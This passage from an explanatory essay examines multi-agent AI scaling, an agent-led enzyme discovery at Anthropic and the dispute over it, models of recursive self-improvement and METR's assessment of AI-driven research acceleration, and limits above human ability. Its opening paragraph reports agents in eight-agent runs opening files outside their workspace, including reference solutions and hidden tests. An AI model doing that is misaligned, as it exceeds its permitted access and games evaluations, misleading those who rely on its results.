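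When the team grew from eight to sixteen agents, messages to a single colleague fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while messages to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34. The total number sent hardly changed, but a message to the whole team reaches every other agent. On these figures, the number of messages received rises from about 120 to 520 per run, so each agent has roughly twice as much to read. In the eight-agent runs, most of the files the agents opened were outside their workspace, including the reference solution and the hidden tests.

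*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, team structures and tasks on six benchmarks. Single agents and teams had the same total amount of reasoning. One kind of team needed 6.2 times as many rounds of reasoning as a single agent. In teams of more than three or four agents, each agent had too little of the team's total left for its own reasoning.

That limit reflects a very small budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. Four agents would get 1,200 tokens each, about two pages of text. A company that can afford more computing for each new agent doesn't face the same tradeoff, though messages between agents still use some of that computing. The study shows that splitting a fixed budget among more agents can make the result worse, but it doesn't rule out that teams of thousands could work.

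Other research has found the same pattern of early gains that level off or reverse. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews this work and reports that researchers attribute the pattern to coordination overhead, redundant output and a lack of diversity. Human teams have coordination overhead too, but a team of identical copies is particularly likely to lack diversity.

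Simple statistics show how costly shared errors can be. Suppose n copies estimate the cost of a bridge, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent estimators, and a million copies are worth ten. Developers can reduce the correlation by using different models, giving agents different information or training specialists, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A human institute of five thousand people, with different teachers and experiences, may therefore have an advantage over five thousand copies of its best scientist.

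### 950 agents and one enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a case that seemed to show what large numbers of agents can do in science. Its biologists wanted new kinds of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that laboratories use in many genetic techniques. DNA databases hold billions of sequences that nobody has examined closely. Ordinary search programs sort them by features that researchers choose in advance, so they miss oddities nobody thought to look for. Experts can notice oddities, but they can't read billions of sequences. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues tested whether language models could notice oddities at that scale.

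*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that began with a single research brief and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. For each task, one agent running Claude Mythos 5 planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions collected about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review. The sessions used 215.6 million tokens, which a person would need more than five working years just to read.

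The main result came from a side investigation. One agent was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus copies the repeats into separate short RNA molecules, but they haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

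Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, soon disputed the claim that this was new. His team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing, and he said they had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had also shared unpublished work with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he finds it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than Anthropic's account suggests.

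Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), describes the discovery as made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to the technical report, people didn't intervene in the search, but they directed the analysis that followed, while Claude wrote and ran the code. People also chose the enzyme family and the database and did all the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist in Texas, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

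Other biologists objected that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that a post making this argument spread widely and that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly supported it. The objection is fair, but it understates what the agents did. Noticing an unexpected pattern and recognising that it matters takes more than routine sorting, and biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd set of repeats.

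If Anthropic's account of the training is right, the agents independently found in a day what a specialised team had found over several years alongside its other work. That would be an impressive saving of time, but it wouldn't put the agents ahead of the best people, because the team had already found the same thing. Establishing the enzyme's function will take experiments, and another 950 agents wouldn't speed those up much.

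### What quantity can replace

Many copies of a system can replace human labour wherever a job can be split into parts and someone can recognise a good result. Examples include searching databases, testing software and trying many routes to a proof. In such work, a system no better than a competent specialist could outperform every human organisation by examining more possibilities than people have time for. Unlike an organisation, it could also move all its copies from one problem to another within a day.

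It is much less clear that quantity can replace quality. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. The crowd had advice from several strong young players and played far better than its average member could have, but it still lost. A single copy of Stockfish would have beaten either side. More voters would have added few new ideas, and the voters couldn't reliably recognize the best idea when someone proposed it.

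A million human-level copies would face the same problem on a question that calls for an unusual insight. If each copy has a small chance of finding the insight and the others can recognise it, the group will probably succeed. But if every copy has the same blind spot, or none can tell the insight from many plausible mistakes, the group will be little better than one of its members. Its best option might then be to build a more capable system, and many copies could share that work too.

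## Whether AI research done by AI would speed up progress

Many copies of an AI system could share the work of AI research, and the results can improve those copies. AI already helps with this work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples from the past ten years, such as finding better algorithms for training neural networks, writing code for new models and running experiments to improve them. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, the result could be a loop that researchers call recursive improvement. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI's contribution grows faster than the remaining research gets harder. By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had sped up progress at one leading company, but much weaker evidence about whether each gain would make the next one come faster.

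### Good's argument

In the 1965 paper that defined the ultraintelligent machine, I. J. Good also argued that building one would set off such a loop. His argument has four steps:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Such a machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
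4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". As Ord points out, he left the fourth step implicit, and it is the weakest. If each machine improves on the one before, first by 50%, then by 25%, then by 12.5% and so on, the improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than 2.4 times as good as the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink too quickly, which Good's premises don't guarantee.

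The second step is true, since designing a machine is intellectual work, but it leaves out the chips, electricity and time also needed to test the design.

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superior in every discipline, so it can't explain how AI would get that far. Modern versions assume only that AI can do AI research about as well as people. The question is then whether progress would speed up from there.

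### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a given set of chips can do. If A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. Let S be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that

A = S^r

where r is the return to research. At r = 1, doubling the total effort doubles A. At r = 0.5, it raises A by only 41%. The model also assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the effort added each day is proportional to A.

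The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

1. Since S = A^(1/r), total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for A to double. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous one.
2. During each doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast as they did at the same stage of the previous one.
3. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1−r)/r). Each doubling takes that many times as long as the one before.

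The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.89 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.8 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 87 months |
| First ten doublings together | 3.1 years | 5 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by about 1,000. At r = 0.7 that takes 27 years, because the research gets harder faster than the researchers improve. At r = 1 the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential. At r = 1.2 every doubling is shorter than the last, and the total time for infinitely many of them is finite:

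1 + 0.89 + 0.89² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.89) ≈ 9

In this idealised case, A becomes infinite after about nine times the length of the first doubling, or a little over four and a half years.

The model holds chips fixed because software can improve much faster than hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that a company can use improved AI for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the paper's backers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic.

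Davidson and colleagues (2026) use a fuller version of the model, which Ord describes. It starts from an equation for the growth of knowledge that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed of progress, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. β is above 0, because the easiest discoveries come first. With a fixed number of human researchers, A grows more slowly than an exponential. But if AI does the research, then L equals CA, where C is computing power, and the equation becomes

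dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, growth is now explosive if λ is greater than β. When λ is 1, r is 1/β, and the model is the same as the one in the table.

In this model, A measures efficiency, so the model describes a growing workforce of equally able researchers. Ord suggests calling the result a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two kinds of improvement separately. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour for the research tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks in that paper's model depend on one another, so a million AI programmers would be little help if they spent most of their time waiting for a person to decide what to try next.

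### Estimates of r and the falling productivity of research

Nobody knows r for AI research with any precision. Computing power, staff and data all grew while algorithms improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from research effort. In a 2025 simulation of the loop, Davidson and Tom Houlden let the starting value of r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At the bottom of this range, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and progress would rapidly stall. At the top, each doubling would take only 0.6 times as long as the last, and progress would accelerate explosively.

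Evidence from other fields doesn't narrow the range much. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research productivity was falling in almost all of the several industries it examined. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. The paper also estimated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

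Falling research productivity is compatible with r above 1, although people often cite this work as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Even at r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.8 times as much effort as the last, but progress still accelerates because the researchers have meanwhile become twice as productive.

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which implies an r of roughly 5. For the economy as a whole, r is only about 0.4 if effort must double every 13 years and income per person doubles every 35 years or so. Both estimates of r are rough because they use yearly rather than cumulative effort. If AI research resembles chip design, the loop could continue even as ideas became much harder to find, but it would fade if AI research resembles the wider economy.

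### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The model also assumes that extra research labour is useful without extra chips. Researchers test most ideas in AI by training models, which requires chips, so a company with millions of AIs doing research might have far more ideas than it could test.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a standard formula that gives labour L and computing power K equal weight,

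output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Suppose L rises a hundredfold while K stays the same. Output rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, less than twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0. Whenever σ is below 1, computing power caps output, however many researchers there are.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research and got two conflicting results. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop. Their other model accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest current models. In that model, σ is about 0, so a larger research workforce achieves almost nothing without more chips.

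Which answer is right depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a trick that works in a small model usually works in a large one, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little computing power, and a clever researcher can reduce the amount needed. If many tricks fail at full scale, every serious test needs a large part of the company's chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research computing and wages, and they call their work a first estimate. Both answers could also be partly right, since small tests may be enough for some kinds of improvement but not others.

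Experiments are only one thing that could stall the self-improvement loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers shortages of human labour, data, computing power to run AI researchers and computing power to train the models they design. Relieving one shortage may leave progress limited by another.

### Why growth would level off

No real quantity becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes otherwise, and treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the equations must take over before then. Mathematicians do the same with exponential growth. A population in an empty habitat grows by dA/dt = kA, but overcrowding eventually matters, and the equation needs another term:

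dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is small, the extra term is negligible and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, growth falls to zero, so the whole curve is S-shaped.

The most predictable limit on how fast AI can speed up AI research is the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Before a new model can help with research, its developer has to train, test and deploy it. At r = 1.2 with a first doubling of six months, the thirtieth doubling would take about six days. Progress couldn't be that fast if each round needed a training run that lasts weeks.

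Ord proves that A can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation took three months and successive generations multiplied A by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, A would rise about 1,000-fold in the first year and grow faster than any exponential, but it would still be finite on every date. He also shows that some equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, produce this kind of growth even with no minimum generation time. Results that depend on the sharp threshold at r = 1 may therefore be partly due to the choice of equation.

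Good ideas could also run out, so that r falls as software approaches the best possible. But if r stayed at 1.2 for ten doublings before dropping to 0.7, A would already have risen about 1,000-fold in three years. Genewein and colleagues also expect an S-shaped curve, but they point out that the automation of AI research has only just begun, so nobody knows how high the curve would rise before bending.

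### Code written and time saved

So far there are three kinds of evidence about the loop, and they measure different things. The easiest to collect is the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. When code takes less effort to write, people also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa nevertheless calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

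Time saved would be a better measure, but it has become hard to obtain. METR ran trials in which experienced programmers listed their tasks and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the 2025 trial, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

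METR (2026) reported in February that repeating the trial with newer tools was difficult because an increasing share of programmers refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Those who refuse probably gain the most from AI, so a trial of the others is likely to underestimate the gain.

Companies therefore tend to ask their staff to estimate the speed-up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one such survey, which Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of its models, and found that it provided little evidence. The problems included the small number of respondents, the wording of the questions and people's poor record at answering such questions. The same caution applies to newer figures. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up from their internal models at about 12 times.

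### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The ultimate test is whether the models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR took no payment and that its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

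The public evidence for METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

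Much of the acceleration does not show in the public models. Mowshowitz observes that those models alone would be consistent with capabilities having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Staff described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the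 next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this, and the 80% figure in particular is a judgement they have to take on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including evidence about bottlenecks. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers. To its credit, METR disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

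METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how these relate to broader ability. The press has sometimes described the finding too broadly. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the difference in four steps:

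1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms. Training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so algorithms have to supply all the acceleration. If they used to supply half of the progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing are equally important, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so it takes four to nine times as much labour to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.
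3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Keeping up the new pace for several months therefore takes a still larger speed-up, perhaps ten times.
4. The speed-up has to be in how fast people work, because ten researchers don't achieve ten times as much as one in the same time. It is as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passed outside.

Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the staff's own figure of 12. The agreement is less impressive because neither number is firm. The staff's figure is informal, and the square root in the calculation comes from an assumption about how important computing is, a question Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle.

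Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples the labour, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast if nothing else changes, and three times as fast if the company also triples its research compute. After accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because a company can expand its experiments without speeding up the growth of its main training runs.

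The dispute matters for the future of the loop because a speed-up that depends on more chips will slow when growth in the chip supply slows, while one that comes from software can continue on the chips a company already has. AI would still deserve some indirect credit for a speed-up from extra chips if it was the reason for buying them.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to considering progress "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it might reach this point imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold,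 though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

None of this measures r. AI can make research much faster today even if each further improvement in AI doesn't make it much faster again. Calculators, for example, transformed accounting, but later improvements to them did not. To show that the loop can sustain itself, researchers would have to find that equal gains take less and less time while the numbers of people and chips grow no faster than before. One year of faster growth isn't enough to tell a one-time speedup from the start of a continuing acceleration.

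### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters of an intelligence explosion haven't met the burden of proof. Growth that keeps accelerating over a long period is rare, so he thinks very good evidence is needed to make it credible. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, which occurs when r is above 1, a strong assumption.

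Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that physical limits will eventually end growth. The growth model already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and the dispute is about whether the difficulty rises quickly enough to keep r below 1. The strength of the bottleneck argument depends on Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate, which no one has ruled out. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but one could still appear later. Physical limits mean that growth will end, but they don't determine how far it goes before then. As Ord argues, the model only has to fit a substantial stretch of the curve to be useful.

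His remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady improvement in performance. Chess programs' ratings, for example, rose roughly linearly while their computing power grew exponentially. One reply is that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. But the objection is hard to dismiss for AI in general, because scores on the Epoch index show the same pattern.

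If a 15-fold rise in effective compute still adds about 14 points, as it recently has each year, a software explosion that raised efficiency 1,000-fold would add about 36 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. Another gain of that size in a year or two would be extraordinary and could well take AI past the best people in many more fields, but it would fall far short of the infinite growth in the equations. AI researchers might also find entirely new methods that break the trend in either direction.

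### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

The technologist and author Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he calculates that this self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research.

The strength of a loop can be expressed as the amount of further improvement g that each unit of improvement leads to. If g is below 1, the total effect of one improvement is

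1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

A loop that would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself has a g of 0.1 to 0.2. After many rounds of that loop, a 10% improvement would grow to 11% to 12.5%, which is useful but far from an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar measure and adds that companies can strengthen one another's loops. For example, each improvement might lead to 0.4 further improvements at the company that made it and 0.4 at each of two rivals that copy it. No company's loop would sustain itself alone, but the three together would have a g of 1.2.

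In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's main reasons. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI's ability should speed it up by less than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. There was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

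METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens the last reason considerably. It doesn't refute the calculation, because progress can speed up even with a weak loop if people and chips drive most of it. In November, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas combined the two observations. According to Smith, they found that progress had accelerated and that each unit of it was costing more. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely, though still possible.

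The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that short, unreliable automation can quickly turn into mastery. In a passage that Smith quotes, he argues that AI research is like mathematics, because people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. AI went from struggling with four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, and notes that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed.

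The comparison holds for parts of the job. For example, an attempt to make a program run faster on a given chip can be clearly scored within minutes. But checking a proof by computer costs a few dollars, while testing a new training method may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and even then the result may not hold for a larger model. Choosing which experiments are worth running is even harder to practise, and the models that Epoch AI tested on its own research in November fell short on this kind of judgement. Patel (2026) concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI is less productive because it still lacks some learning abilities.

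Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of AI hype, warns against treating separate stages as one. A company can hand a task to AI without automating it fully, automate every task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. Faster progress does not by itself amount to recursive improvement, and recursive improvement need not be explosive. He points to programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off.

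Narayanan also expects people to remain a bottleneck, because they will do whatever work between tasks can't be clearly specified. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen this slowdown if everyone relies on similar models and their ideas converge. METR's results suggest that Anthropic had reached the stage of faster progress, at least on well-specified tasks, but they don't show that it had gone further. Narayanan's view that people will remain essential is a prediction about what AI will be unable to learn, and such predictions have often failed.

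### Whether every discipline would gain

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at virtually every cognitive task. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because AI research could rapidly become far more efficient without making AI any better at, for example, diplomacy.

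AI research done by AI would probably bring some gains in every discipline. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed to train a model works for legal texts as well as for programs. Better memory would help with both a long medical history and a long proof. AI researchers could also do work that companies now neglect because it doesn't pay, such as writing detailed rubrics for historical essays or building practice tasks for town planners. If progress in minor disciplines depends mainly on whether anyone works on them, cheap research labour would remove much of the problem.

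The loop would most reliably improve what its researchers could measure. An AI system that tries a thousand changes to a training method would probably use benchmark scores to decide which to keep. A change that made a model better at programming would show up in those scores within hours, but one that made it a wiser negotiator might not show up at all, so the system could unknowingly discard it.

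Faster AI research also can't speed up evidence that has to come from outside the computer. Suppose that in mathematics 2% of the time needed to reach general superiority consists of waiting for such evidence, and that in medicine 40% does. If AI research becomes ten times faster, then by Amdahl's law mathematics gets there

1 / (0.02 + 0.98/10) ≈ 8.5

times sooner, and medicine only 2.2 times sooner. The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The same loop would widen AI's lead in mathematics before it closed the gap in medicine.

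Much therefore depends on whether AI researchers could build systems that learn from less evidence. People show this is possible. A great barrister has argued perhaps a few thousand cases, and a great historian has written a few dozen papers, so neither needed millions of scored attempts. If the loop produced a system that learned as efficiently as they do, it could learn any discipline from existing evidence, and all its copies could share what each one learned. This would be a much more general gain than another improvement in programming. A system that learned new games quickly would be an early sign of it.

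An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would match or somewhat exceed the best people, since it could study far more cases than anyone has time for. Going well beyond them in medicine or economics might require evidence that nobody has collected. In philosophy and the arts, AI researchers would also have to decide what counts as an improvement, and faster research would help AI meet their chosen standard sooner without improving the standard itself.

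## How much room there is above human ability

Faster AI research can improve AI only as far as the tasks allow. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. Chess left a great deal of room for improvement, and programs now play far better than the best people. Physics, logic and mathematics set absolute limits in every discipline, but these limits either lie far above human ability or apply to people and machines alike. Randomness and slow experiments probably matter more, because they limit how well anyone can predict events and how quickly anyone can get results.

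### Tasks with little room and tasks with a lot

Some tasks leave no room above human ability. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, few enough for a person to learn the right move in each. Other tasks leave no room because the outcome is random. In an example from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. A superintelligence that saw only the earlier tosses could do no better. If the coins are biased, there is some room, because a good player will notice the bias and change the guess.

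Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions, far too many to learn. In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the human rankings with a rating of 2804, which ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) calls his lowest since 2010. His two closest rivals were 12 points behind. The program-testing group CCRL (2026) had rated the chess program Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 that May. If both ratings were on the same scale, the 988-point gap would mean odds of nearly 300 to one in the program's favour, leaving draws aside.

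The two scales aren't the same, because CCRL's programs play one another, not people. Ratings differ even between CCRL's own lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. The true lead over Carlsen could therefore differ from 988 by hundreds of points, but nobody doubts that it is very large.

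The programs play far better than the three best human players, so those players are not close to the limit of the game, even though they are within 12 points of one another. When the best people in a field perform about equally well, it may be because they share the same human limitations.

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove a limit on how much improvement is possible. The school method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and no method can take fewer than about n², because the answer has n² entries to fill in. Between 1969 and 2024, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, with a Lean proof, which closed about a third of the remaining gap to 2. No future system, however intelligent, can lower the exponent by more than another 0.25.

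### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, such as winning a game.
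- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
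- Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate.

The weights reward agents for preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

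The invented example below compares a chess specialist with a modest generalist in three environments.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Slightly harder pattern | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 0.001 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The specialist plays perfect chess but gets only about a sixth of the generalist's score. A real description of chess would take far more than 10 bits, so chess would have much less weight in the score. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has less universal intelligence than a simple program that records which actions have brought the highest rewards and usually repeats them.

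This makes the measure a poor guide to general superiority. A legal dispute or a sick patient also takes a very long program to describe, so the formula gives law and medicine almost no weight. A system could overtake the best people in every discipline and gain less in Υ than a system that got slightly better at simple patterns. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the measure could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest, but that would bring back the disputes about which tasks to include.

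The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists usually ignore this difference, but 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for these weights. A computer can approach Υ but can't calculate it exactly, which is why Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found the measure hard to turn into a practical test.

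### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter also defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations so far, and gives simpler ones more weight.
2. After each new observation, it increases the weight of the environments that predicted it well and reduces the weight of the others.
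3. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring, averaged over all these environments.
4. It takes the first action of the best course and starts again.

AIXI explores without needing a separate instruction to do so. It tries something new whenever the information is likely to bring enough reward later, and stops when it has learned enough.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Programs can approximate AIXI better with more computing power, but in the simplest versions each equal gain takes much more computing than the last. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which gives a limit on an engine's efficiency but not a way to build the engine.

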